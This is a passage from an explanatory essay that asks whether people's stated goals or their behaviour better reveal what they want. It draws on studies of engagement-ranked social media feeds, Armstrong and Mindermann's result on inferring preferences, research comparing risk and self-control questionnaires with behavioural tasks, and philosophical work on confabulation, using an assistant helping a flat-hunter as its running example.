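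Participants also rated the people who wrote the algorithm's picks as angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and by 0.75 for political posts. The picks were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Readers felt slightly happier after seeing the picks, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their feeds keep people coming back.

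The study uses what users said they wanted as the standard, so it shows that engagement and stated preferences disagree, but can't show by itself which is right. Someone who trusts clicks could reply that people do want angry political posts but sincerely believe they don't.

### Giving people the posts they asked for

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty posts for each person by how much that person had said they wanted them, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and hostile.

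But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping posts by people on the other political side. The new ranking showed readers less hostility towards their own side, but about as much towards the other side as before. A feed that follows stated preferences may therefore show people less of what their opponents think.

This may be bad for public debate, but it isn't evidence that people were wrong about what they wanted. A user can know that they would rather not hear from the other side. The researchers also found that when a user wanted two posts equally, breaking the tie in favor of the less hostile one could greatly reduce hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

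The re-ranking drew on only twenty posts, about half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so the pool may have contained few civil posts from opponents. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats.

Companies already use stated preferences to some extent. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms predict users' answers to survey questions about posts and use the predictions in ranking. They agreed that this can make users more likely to stay. But engagement still dominates ranking. Studies have also found that users often struggle to get the recommendations they say they want, even when a platform gives them controls.

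Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment in which a feed showed people fewer toxic posts and fewer posts from the most prolific users, without making the platform less enjoyable. The researchers decided what to demote, so the experiment doesn't test whether users can steer a feed well. But it suggests that people can enjoy a feed that doesn't maximise engagement.

### What people actually and ideally want to read

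An earlier experiment looked at how people felt after reading what an algorithm recommended. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers then trained models to predict both answers from people's reactions to other articles.

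A new group of 6,488 people then reacted to 42 of the articles. Some were given the article that the models predicted they would actually most want to read, others the one they would ideally most want to read, and a control group a random article. Participants could choose between the recommended article and a random one from a set of ten, but everyone read the recommended one regardless, so the researchers could compare reactions without the results depending on who had chosen to read it.

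The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. Apart from the choice of article, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale:

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
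| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People given the ideal recommendation also said they would pay about 19% more for the service. An algorithm that learned only from clicks would have favoured articles that left people feeling worse off. But people would also have enjoyed those articles more, so which recommendation is better depends on what the reader wants. Someone who asks for light reading on a train may have no use for personal finance tips.

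These results still rely on self-reports, and each person read only one article. A person's idea of worthwhile reading could shape both what they say they would ideally read and whether they feel better off afterwards. Agreement between the two therefore supports stated preferences less strongly than agreement with an outside measure of well-being would.

In their experiment, Khambatta and colleagues used people's own reports to learn both what they actually wanted to read and what they thought they should read. The models trained on "actual" wants attracted more clicks, so people could report this difference with some accuracy. A user who clicks on gossip and asks for less of it may know both that it tempts them and that they want less of it, in which case the clicks aren't evidence of a goal that introspection missed.

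### Replying to a post is not the same as wanting it

Some kinds of engagement fit people's stated values much better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. They compared the importance each user gave to 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, with the values a language model detected in posts.

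Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to run against their values, with an average correlation of −0.15. The researchers then looked at how people had engaged with posts over the next 24 hours:

| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
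|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to a post because they disagree with it. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X is known to have given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which users argue with posts and the algorithm then shows them more posts of that kind.

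The researchers haven't tested this explanation with an experiment, and the data on personal engagement came from only 149 people. A replication again found that the algorithm promoted posts against Democrats' values, but for Republicans the correlation was slightly positive. Likes and reposts both agreed with what people said they valued, which is evidence against the idea that words and behaviour generally conflict.

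The flat-hunter might share a listing with a friend and comment under it, "Who would want to live above this?" A system that counts comments and shares would record both as signs of interest.

### Why people click on things they don't want

Even if the flat-hunter knows exactly what they want and always reports their reasons accurately, they might click on a flat above a bar because it was at the top of the page, they open every new listing out of habit, they were curious about the roof terrace, or nothing else was available that week. They may also click on things they are trying to resist, as the news experiment suggests.

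Position affects clicks on search results much as it affected choices in the stocking study. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people click more on results near the top even when better ones are further down, partly because they stop looking once they find something good enough. Search engineers measured this effect with eye-tracking and changed their ranking algorithms to allow for it.

To account for habit, Morewedge and colleagues suggest comparing new users with experienced ones. They also suggest observing people for longer, so that an algorithm learns more about what they think they should do and less about what they want in the moment. Even a long record can mislead, though. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, people explore less than would be good for them, so their past choices understate how much they like variety.

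What the algorithm recommends can itself change the choice. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a paper on Netflix, includes a model in which a recommendation adds a bonus to a title's value when the user chooses. The user picks the recommended title over a better one whenever:

value of the better title − value of the recommended title < bonus

Suppose a user values one film at 10 and another at 8, and a Netflix recommendation adds 3 to a film's appeal. If Netflix recommends the second film, the user will watch it, because 8 + 3 is more than 10. The user knows which film they like better, but someone who infers their preferences from the viewing record will get the order wrong.

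### The inversion problem

Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem. It arises when we want to know about a mental state, such as a preference, but have data only on behaviour and so have to work backwards. They compare it to sonar. A submarine commander knows how long a sound takes to return, but also needs to know how fast sound travels through the water to calculate the distance. If the commander has the wrong speed, more echoes won't correct the error.

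More click data can make an algorithm better at predicting clicks without making it better at finding what people want. Inferring what people want from their clicks requires a theory of how wanting something leads to clicking on it.

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with an audit of Facebook. In the United States, the main feed ranked posts lower when the user and the friend who posted were of different races, even after the auditors controlled for how much the content interested the user. An audit in India found the same for Hindu users and their Muslim friends. But when asked how much they wanted to see particular posts, users seemed to value posts from both groups of friends equally.

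One explanation is that people scroll quickly and without much thought, so the feed learned a bias they wouldn't endorse. Two other findings support this. Facebook's algorithm for suggesting new friends didn't show the same bias, and people choose friends more deliberately than they scroll. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase bias.

On Twitter, by contrast, ranking by stated preference favoured users' own political side, because they said they wanted fewer posts from their opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that this preference may be partly deliberate. If so, people designing ranking algorithms can't assume that favouring one's own group is always a reflex to correct.

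Kleinberg and colleagues propose giving more weight to deliberate actions than to automatic ones, and mention that commenting may be more deliberate than clicking. The results from X suggest some caution, because a person can put a lot of thought into arguing with a stranger. Deliberate behaviour may be better evidence of what someone means to do, but this doesn't make it evidence of what they want to see.

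They also define a preference as what people would choose if they deliberated more, which favours reflection. They accept that nobody can measure true preferences. Someone who thinks people reveal more about themselves in unguarded moments will disagree with them about what counts as a true preference, and click data can't resolve that disagreement.

### Opposite goals, same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from their errors, even in principle. They describe a person with two unknowns. One is a reward function, R, which gives a score to each action in each situation and represents the person's goals. The other is a planner, p, which turns those goals into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes:

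behaviour = p(R)

Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation can't work out the person's goals, R, from that behaviour alone, because for any goals, some planner would produce the same behaviour. For example, a planner could ignore the goals and produce that behaviour whatever they were.

The same behaviour even fits the opposite goals. If p and R explain what someone does, then so do −R and a planner that treats every goal as its reverse. Applied to the flat-hunter, the two explanations are:

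- They want to live near bars, and they pick the flats that suit this goal best.
- They want to live far from bars, and they pick the flats that suit this goal worst.

Both predict the same shortlist, now and for any flats the person might see in future.

When two explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds only a few instructions, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person has no goals and just happens to act this way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a person is more complicated because it has to specify when and how far the person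 is biased.

### Assumptions that narrow the options

The obvious reply is that nobody tries to choose the worst flat. We can rule out the second explanation if we assume that people usually do somewhat better at pursuing their goals than at defeating them. The formula for choices between homes relied on this assumption by taking β, the measure of how consistently a person picks the higher-valued home, to be positive. Reversing the signs of β and every attribute weight would have left the predicted choices unchanged, so the researchers needed the assumption to infer people's weights from their choices.

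Armstrong and Mindermann would accept this reply. They say their result is "no reason for despair", and note that people constantly judge what others want and often agree. They argue that people must bring shared assumptions to these judgments, because the assumptions can't come from observation alone.

Assuming that people are fairly sensible still leaves their goals unclear in many cases. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, from the odds, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think, from his confidence, that his hand is stronger. These goals are opposites, but Alice could rationally call with either one.

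The same doubt applies to the flat-hunter's shortlist. The flat-hunter may like nightlife and know the streets are noisy, or may want quiet and believe the streets are peaceful because the listings didn't include noise levels. An assistant can learn more by adding noise levels to the listings and seeing whether the choices change.

The assistant can deal with position in a similar way. Suppose every flat near a bar appeared at the top of the page, and the flat-hunter's interest in these flats was 2 points higher than in the others. The assistant can't tell whether nightlife added 2 points and position nothing, or position added 3 points and nightlife took away 1. Shuffling the order would let it separate the two effects, because the flats near bars would no longer always be at the top. But shuffling can't remove the effect of curiosity about a roof terrace, because the terrace is part of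 the flat wherever it appears on the page.

Here the person's own statement can help, because "I want a quiet street" makes some explanations of the shortlist much less likely. The statement is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too, and we need to assume that a sincere speaker usually has a fair idea of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply adopting people's self-assessments, since even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values.

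But inferring goals from clicks also requires assuming that people mostly click on what serves their goals. Clicks avoid errors of introspection, but things other than people's goals also influence what they click. Step 5 is therefore wrong to treat behaviour as the safer evidence for that reason alone.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a practical way to check the assumption about clicks. A company can ask a small sample of users what they want, learn which behaviours go with which answers, and apply those patterns to everyone else. In their smart pantry example, the company might learn from a survey that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of crisps a week, while 18-year-old athletes mind much less. An empty packet could then count as weaker evidence of what the 50-year-olds want than of what the athletes want.

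An assistant with only one user can ask them directly. It could ask a flat-hunter who shortlisted a flat above a bar whether they would like the flat more or less if the bar closed. This would be better than asking why they shortlisted it, since people often get such reasons wrong.

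## Risk and self-control: questionnaires compared with behavioural tests

In research on risk-taking and self-control, questionnaires have mostly revealed more about people than laboratory tasks have. If step 5 is correct that behaviour is better evidence than words, the tasks should have done better. Many things besides users' goals influence what they click on in a feed, and laboratory tasks reduce these influences by giving everyone the same choices under the same conditions, often for real money.

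Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, had 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin spend a day completing 39 measures of risk-taking:

- Twenty-two came from questionnaires. One asked, "Are you generally a risk-taking person or do you try to avoid risks?" Others asked how likely people would be to do something specific, such as go white-water rafting when the river is high.
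- Nine came from behavioural tasks. In one, people pumped up a simulated balloon, earning more with each pump but losing the money if it burst. In others, they chose between lotteries.
- Eight came from questions about risky activities in people's own lives, such as smoking, drinking and gambling.

Financial companies often use questionnaires like these to assess how much risk a client wants to take. Researchers who prefer behavioural tests object that people can call themselves daring without risking anything.

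If all 39 measures captured the same willingness to take risks, people who scored high on one should have scored high on the others. Frey and colleagues found little sign of this, especially for the tasks:

| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two questionnaire measures | 0.20 |
| Two reports of risky activities | 0.18 |
| Two task measures | 0.08 |
| A questionnaire measure and a report of risky activities | 0.13 |
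| A questionnaire measure and a task measure | 0.06 |
| A task measure and a report of risky activities | 0.03 |

The researchers also ranked everyone from most to least risk-taking on each measure. People's average ranks across the tasks were almost what random rankings would have produced. Someone who kept pumping the balloon might well have chosen the safe lottery. Results on the lottery tasks were related to one another, though, so people's choices in one lottery task may still be a fair guide to their choices in another.

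The results of the behavioural tasks agreed too little with one another to be used to judge whether people describe themselves correctly. Someone who calls themselves cautious but pumps the balloon many times might have appeared cautious on another task, so the balloon result alone doesn't show that they are wrong about themselves.

### How stable the scores are

A measure of a lasting trait should give similar results when people take it again. Retest reliability is how closely the two sets of scores match. It is high if the people who scored highest the first time also score highest the second time, and near zero if people's rankings change at random.

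Frey and colleagues retested 109 of their participants after six months. Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues retested 150 people on self-control and related traits (*Large-scale analysis of test–retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, 2019). The average gap between sessions was 115 days, according to an earlier poster on the project (Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues, *A large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, 2017). Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues report the average results in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (2019).

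*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most extensive evidence, pooling 33 long-running studies with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. It used a statistical model to separate random error from real change in people over time.

| | Questionnaires | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking, retest after six months | 0.68 | 0.46 |
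| Self-control and related traits, retest after about four months | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Risk-taking, pooled estimate of reliability | 0.61 | 0.25 |

The three rows use different calculations, so comparing figures within a row is safer than comparing them between rows. Questionnaires were more reliable in all three. In the pooled data, the tasks were less reliable even though they usually involved many choices, while most of the questionnaire measures were a single question.

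Questionnaire answers still go out of date. Bagaïni and colleagues found that the match between people's old and new answers weakened substantially as the time between them grew, and that it weakened more than the match between results on behavioural tasks. An assistant shouldn't assume that what someone said about their appetite for risk five years ago is still true.

### What low reliability does to a correlation

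Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with everything else. The usual formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose a questionnaire and a task measured exactly the same trait, so that the true correlation was 1. With the average retest figures from Frey and colleagues' study, the highest correlation we could expect to observe would be:

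√(0.68 × 0.46) = 0.56

Low reliability can therefore make two good measures of the same trait seem to agree only partly. But the average correlation between questionnaires and tasks was 0.06, far below the limit of 0.56. Dividing 0.06 by 0.56 to correct for the error gives only about 0.11. When Frey and colleagues made this correction for each pair of measures, the gap between questionnaires and tasks remained, although the correction is untrustworthy for the least reliable tasks.

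Bagaïni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Agreement depended much more on whether both measures were of the same kind and covered the same area of life, such as driving or investment. Questionnaires and tasks seem to disagree mainly because they measure different things.

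### Why a good experiment can be a poor test of a person

Researchers often study self-control with the Stroop task, in which people might see the word "red" printed in blue ink and have to name the colour of the ink. Almost everyone is slower when the word and the ink conflict, so the task reliably shows this effect, but it can be a poor way to compare people's self-control.

Psychonomic Society's *Reproducible studies may not generate reliable individual differences* explains that a measure can be reliable in this sense only if people differ enough from one another. An invented example shows why. Suppose conflict slows the average person by 100 milliseconds, and chance shifts each person's score by a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds each time they take the test. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people:

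reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance from chance)

If people's true scores have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds and measurement error has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, reliability is 10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.20. If the standard deviation of true scores is 40 milliseconds instead, reliability rises to 40² / (40² + 20²) = 0.80. The average slowdown is 100 milliseconds in both cases. An experimenter who cares only about the average would probably prefer the first test, because the effect is easier to detect when people differ less.

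Enkavi and colleagues confirmed that their tasks were less reliable than their questionnaires because people differed less from one another on the tasks. Researchers can reduce measurement error by running more trials or using better statistical models, so some tasks can be made more reliable.

This explanation fits the self-control tasks better than the risk tasks. In Frey and colleagues' retest, scores varied about as much between people on the risk tasks as on the questionnaires, but people's rankings changed more between sessions on the risk tasks. Something else must have made the risk tasks less stable.

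### Many occasions against one sitting

Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer a question about risk by remembering episodes from their lives. Someone might think of how they drive, a job they quit before finding another, and a holiday when they refused to jump off some rocks. If they recall similar episodes six months later, they will probably give a similar answer. The researchers didn't test this idea directly, but it would help explain why answers to different questions agreed with one another.

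A summary of many occasions can be reliable even if each occasion reveals little. If r is the reliability of one occasion, and the occasions are equally informative, the reliability of an average over n of them is:

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If behaviour on one occasion has a reliability of 0.10, an average over 10 occasions has a reliability of 0.53, and an average over 50 has a reliability of 0.85. People forget dull occasions and dwell on dramatic ones, so their memories won't give a perfect average, but even a rough summary of several years can be more stable than behaviour on one afternoon.

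Tasks also collect many responses, but usually in one sitting and one artificial setting. Adding thirty more balloons would better estimate how someone pumps balloons that day, but it wouldn't average out a bad mood, confusion about the instructions, or a lack of interest in the few francs at stake. Frey and colleagues also suggest that people may form a preference on the spot in response to how a task presents its risks, which would explain why results differ so much from task to task.

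If Frey and colleagues are right, comparing questionnaires with tasks is partly a comparison of two records of behaviour, because a questionnaire answer partly reports on years of behaviour while a task records a few minutes of it.

It also means that a reliable answer needn't come from introspective access. A person may know they take risks because they remember taking them, much as a close friend would. Similarly, the flat-hunter might know they sleep badly on noisy streets because they remember doing so. An assistant would have good reason to believe them even if the flat-hunter had no special insight into why the noise bothers them.

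### Predicting drinking, smoking and income

Stable answers aren't necessarily accurate, because someone who wrongly believes they are cautious can say so every time they are asked. We also need to know whether the answers predict anything else.

Eisenberg and colleagues tested this with 522 people recruited online, who completed 22 questionnaires and 37 tasks related to self-control, impulsivity and other traits. They condensed the results into 12 questionnaire scores and 5 task scores, which they used to predict eight outcomes, including binge drinking, daily smoking, obesity, mental health, and a combination of income and life milestones. They tested the predictions on people whose data they hadn't used to fit the models.

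| | Questionnaire scores | Task scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of variation explained | 10% | 1% |
| Highest share for any outcome | 29% | 6% |
| Outcomes predicted better than chance | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Adding the task scores to the questionnaire scores made a noticeable difference only for income and life milestones.

Poor reliability is unlikely to be the main reason the tasks did so badly. A measure with a reliability of 0.45 could explain up to 45% of the variation in an outcome recorded without error. Eisenberg and colleagues also combined many tasks into scores that were much more reliable than the individual results. The scores measured something stable about people, but it had little to do with how much they drank or smoked. The researchers suggest that the tasks may involve abilities that don't matter much for these outcomes, or may be too artificial to reflect everyday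 life.

The questionnaires did better than the behavioural tests but still left, on average, 90% of the variation unexplained. An assistant that inferred one user's drinking habits from an impulsivity questionnaire would therefore often be wrong.

### Self-reports predicting other self-reports

All the outcomes in this study were also self-reported, which gave the questionnaires an advantage. Someone who plays down their drinking to look respectable may also describe themselves as self-controlled, and the two answers will then agree even if both are false. The same can happen when a person is sincerely mistaken about themselves, and this case matters more for the argument about introspection.

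Some questions were also close in content to the outcomes they predicted. A score for how well people said they controlled their emotions alone predicted mental health, and a score for uncontrolled eating predicted obesity. A person who says they are anxious and easily upset is likely to report poor mental health too.

Eisenberg and colleagues also suggest that people may infer their traits from the outcomes: "I drink heavily, therefore I am impulsive". The answer about impulsivity would then be an indirect report of drinking. An assistant might still find it useful, but we could not learn from it whether the person can detect by introspection a trait that caused the drinking.

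None of these four studies used independently recorded outcomes to compare questionnaires with tasks. In Frey and colleagues' study, people reported their own smoking, drinking and other risky activities. Enkavi and colleagues examined reliability rather than prediction. Bagaïni and colleagues didn't test predictions either, and they call for studies that use hospital visits, investment portfolios and arrest records.

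The best evidence that the questionnaires measure more than self-image is that their results agree with what other people report. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity in which self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with reports from people who knew the participants, while behavioural tasks correlated with those reports at only about 0.1. Friends can be fooled, and they learn about a person partly from what the person tells them, but they have usually seen enough to notice if someone who claims to be careful often loses money betting on horses.

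### Long records of real behaviour

An assistant that can read two years of a person's spending has much better behavioural evidence than a balloon task provides. The record also covers many occasions, including the dull ones that people forget. So although questionnaires have an advantage over laboratory tasks, they may have none over a long record, which may even be the better evidence.

People reported their risky activities from memory, but the reports concerned specific behaviour, such as how many cigarettes they smoked a day. In Frey and colleagues' study, these reports had an average retest correlation of 0.65, close to the 0.68 for questionnaires about attitudes to risk. Bagaïni and colleagues also found nearly equal reliability overall, at 0.60 and 0.61. But the reliability of activity reports varied much more by subject than that of questionnaires, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18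 for ethical risks. Everyday behaviour can therefore be stable, even if behaviour in short tasks often isn't.

A stable behavioural record can still be a poor guide to what someone wants. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that risky activities depend on opportunity as well as appetite for risk, since people who own a car have more chances to drive dangerously. They also mention addiction. A smoker who badly wants to stop may still smoke every day, giving an assistant a very consistent behavioural record that conflicts with their goal.

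Most of the questionnaires don't ask about goals either. Someone can accurately describe themselves as a risk-taker while wishing they were more careful. These studies support trusting people's descriptions of how they usually behave more than their behaviour during a few minutes in a laboratory. They are only indirect evidence about statements such as "I want to take fewer risks with my savings."

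Short records of real choices may have some of the same problems as laboratory tasks. Chen and colleagues couldn't reliably estimate an individual's tastes from about six conversations, even though participants rated real AI responses. The flat-hunter's shortlist covers only two weeks and the flats on the market at the time. Before treating the shortlist as evidence that they don't mind noise, the assistant could ask about any noisy places they have lived in and how well they slept there.

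## What the six cases show about causes, reasons and goals

In the six groups of experiments, researchers asked people about different things and checked their answers against different standards.

| Case | What people reported | What researchers checked it against | How accurate the reports were | Kind of report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockings | Why they picked a pair | The effect of position on shoppers as a group | Nobody mentioned position | Cause |
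| Choice blindness | Why they preferred a face they had turned down | The choice they had made seconds earlier | People reported 13% of swaps at the time in the 2005 study | Cause |
| Homes and films | How much each attribute had counted | Weights fitted to their choices | Average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 for homes, 0.57 for films | Attribute weight |
| AI responses | Which qualities mattered to them | Their ratings of responses | Almost no match using text features, a modest one using other people's impressions | General priority |
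| Social media feeds | Which posts they wanted to see | Mostly nothing, since researchers used the reports to judge the feed | Mostly not scored | Goal |
| Risk and self-control | What they are usually like | Retests and other self-reports | More stable than behavioural tasks, and better at predicting outcomes such as drinking | Trait or habit |

People did worst when the question was about a cause. Only the feed studies included questions about anything close to a goal, and the researchers mostly treated the answers as true. So none of these studies showed that anyone was wrong about a long-held goal, but hardly any of them tested for this.

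### When reports fail

Reports failed most clearly when something affected people without their noticing, as the position of the stockings did. They also failed when the options were very similar and when people described what they wanted in abstract terms such as "factual and informative". People choosing homes did well. They had fewer of these difficulties, because the homes differed and a table listed every attribute the researchers later asked about.

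These comparisons are rough because the studies differ in many other ways. The stockings were identical, and people's choices among them were also influenced by something nobody would think of, so we can't tell how much each problem contributed.

Not all of these failures point to a lack of introspective access. People who don't notice that position affected their choice are unaware of one of its causes, but accepting the wrong one of two similar faces may only reflect a weak preference. When people's priorities don't match their ratings, the researchers may have measured the wrong thing.

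Chen and colleagues give four explanations for a weak or inconsistent match of this kind. People may lack insight into what they reward. The researchers' measure may not capture the quality people had in mind. Averaging, or a general impression of how good a model is, may create a match that has little to do with the particular quality. Or people may value different things in different conversations. Chen and colleagues note that researchers rarely separate these possibilities. Only the first is a failure of self-knowledge. In the second, for example, a flat-hunter may know exactly what they mean by "quiet", such as no music after midnight, while the assistant is measuring traffic.

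### Scoring words against choices

Most of the studies that scored people's reports scored them against behaviour. So did *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), in which 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent received the instructions, and another received the 13 choices. Both predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs, and the researchers treated those later choices as the "ground truth". The agent with past choices got 74% right, and the one with instructions got 71%.

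Suppose someone writes "go for the higher average payment", a figure the screen showed for each lottery. They then face two decisions, which are invented here but follow a pattern the experiment tested:

- $30 for certain, or an 80% chance of $40 (an average of $32)
- a 25% chance of $30 (an average of $7.50), or a 20% chance of $40 (an average of $8)

They take the certain $30 in the first and the chance of $40 in the second. People often choose this way, although it conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk. The second decision is the first with both chances divided by four, so the theory implies their preference shouldn't change.

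An agent that follows the instruction is marked wrong on the first decision, whether the mistake was in the instruction or the choice. The person might look back and say "I like a sure thing, I should have mentioned that", which would mean the instruction was incomplete, or "I should have stuck to my rule", which would mean the choice was the mistake. People who made more choices of this kind were harder to predict from either source, especially from their instructions, but this doesn't show whether they would have wanted to correct their instructions or their choices.

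Past choices also had an advantage because the second set of lotteries resembled the first. If someone carried a habit from one set to the other, the agent that had seen the habit got credit for predicting it, even if the person would have liked to drop it.

The researchers attribute the gap between the agents largely to the difficulty of writing instructions. When they had an AI write instructions in the same setting, its instructions worked about as well as the choice data. This shows that words can convey the information, but the subjects may not have known it themselves, because an AI can describe a pattern in someone's choices that the person has never noticed.

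The feed studies have the opposite limitation, because when researchers judge a feed by what users say they want, those statements can't turn out to be wrong. A fairer standard would be one that both stated goals and choices could fail to meet, such as how content the flat-hunter is after a year in the flat. But researchers would usually have to ask the flat-hunter, and even someone who is content might have been happier elsewhere.

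The scores in the table therefore mostly measure how well people's words describe or predict their choices. That is useful to a company trying to predict the next click. An assistant helping someone find a home also needs to know whether those choices are worth repeating, which it can't learn from a study that defines them as correct.

### A sincere reason need not be the cause

Step 2 of the argument for discounting people's stated goals is the inference that, because people make mistakes about causes, they lack introspective access to what drives them. Sandis (2015) argues in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* that many of these mistakes are not about people's reasons. He distinguishes the consideration someone acted on from whatever made it seem persuasive.

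His example is Professor Moody, whose moods affect his grading although he believes he grades purely on merit. Moody finds an essay's reference to Julio Iglesias pedestrian, though in another mood he might have found it imaginative. If he marks the essay down and says it was pedestrian, he correctly names the consideration he acted on, even though he is wrong about how fair his grading is. His mood explains why he saw the essay that way.

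Sandis gives a similar account of the stockings. Position is rarely anyone's reason for picking a pair, but it may have led shoppers to think the right-hand pair was smoother, and they may have picked it because they thought so. If so, they were right about their reason even though they were wrong about the stockings. He points out that a disease can be the reason for a cow's death, but nobody would call it the cow's reason for dying. The interviewers' "why?" could likewise have meant either the consideration the shoppers acted on or the cause of their choice.

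He also proposes asking whether people would have acted the same way whatever they took their reasons to be. People who buy a detergent because of its attractive packaging would not have, because the packaging works by making them believe the detergent is better. The people who gave the psychologist Jonathan Haidt reasons for condemning harmless violations of taboos would have, since they abandoned one reason after another and rarely changed their minds. Sandis concludes that they held the belief for no reason.

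This defence works for the stockings only if the shoppers formed their opinions before choosing. A shopper who thought "this one is smoother" before she chose gave her real reason, but one who thought of it only when the interviewer asked made it up. Nisbett and Wilson recorded what people said after announcing a choice, so either could have happened. Asking people to think aloud while they compared the pairs would give better evidence.

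The defence doesn't work for choice blindness, where some people praised features that only the rejected face had. Sandis suggests that such people may have had no reason for their original choice, and invented one because they assumed there must have been one. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge (2018)* offers a related explanation, that people confabulate because they want to have met an obligation to know the reasons for their attitudes. Having no reason is plausible when someone glanced at two similar faces, but much less so when they decided to leave a noisy street after years of bad sleep.

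People can also be wrong about why they want something and right that they want it. The flat-hunter may say they want quiet because they work from home, when the real cause is a childhood beside a railway line, but they do still want quiet. *Authoring choices and constructing the self* states that confabulated reasons for an attitude do not necessarily compromise a person's knowledge of the attitude.

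Andreotta (2020), in *Confabulation and Introspection*, defends introspection along these lines. He accepts that people sometimes credit themselves with beliefs and intentions they don't have, but denies that the experiments show a lack of introspective access to these attitudes. He argues, for example, that a split-brain patient, whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected, invented an explanation for an action but not an intention. If he is right, step 2 may hold for many causes but fail for goals.

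### Stating a goal as making up one's mind

Step 3 treats a stated goal as a report on what drives the speaker, but when someone asks what you want, you may answer by deciding on a goal. The philosopher Richard Moran developed a view of this kind in 2001, and Strijbos and de Bruin set it out and criticise it in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (2015).

If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally think about the weather, not about your own mind. Moran holds that you settle what you believe by reaching a conclusion about the weather. He thinks others should defer to you about your beliefs mainly because it is up to you to form them, even if you are a poor observer of your own psychology. He extends this view to other attitudes.

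On this view, a flat-hunter who is asked what matters most thinks about sleep, rent and evenings out, and concludes that a quiet street does. They may have had no settled goal to misreport until then. If stating a goal means making up one's mind, a goal formed on the spot can be as authoritative as an old one, although the person has had less time to test it. It would be weak evidence if stating a goal meant reporting something already in memory.

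A stated goal is then partly a commitment, and people can fail to keep a commitment without having said anything false. Someone who resolves to run on Sunday but stays in bed may have meant it and only need help getting up. The flats near bars could likewise show that the flat-hunter is failing to act on the goal, without showing that they were wrong to say they had it.

Sincere commitment isn't always enough, though. Strijbos and de Bruin imagine a parent who decides, after careful thought, that time with their children matters more than promotion, and then keeps working late. Each time their spouse objects, the parent thinks it over, reaches the same conclusion and works late again, until eventually the spouse stops listening.

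On Moran's view, the parent can do little except deliberate again. He regards techniques for managing one's own attitudes as a kind of manipulation. Strijbos and de Bruin think this is too strict, because deciding for good reasons to go jogging or call a friend is very different from giving in to a drug craving. They prefer the philosopher Victoria McGeer's view that people earn authority over what they say about themselves by living up to it, which they can do through habits, reminders or changes to their surroundings.

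Even a confabulated preference could become true if the person goes on to act on it. Strijbos and de Bruin imagine a shopper who picks a pair of stockings because of its position but wrongly says she chose it for its knit. From then on, she buys that knit and recommends it to friends. She was wrong about what caused her first choice, but she now has the preference she described.

A brief version of this may have happened in the 2013 choice blindness experiment, where people who missed a swap often later chose the face they had first rejected. The experimenters had supplied the false description. Later agreement between someone's words and behaviour therefore doesn't show that a description was right when they first accepted it.

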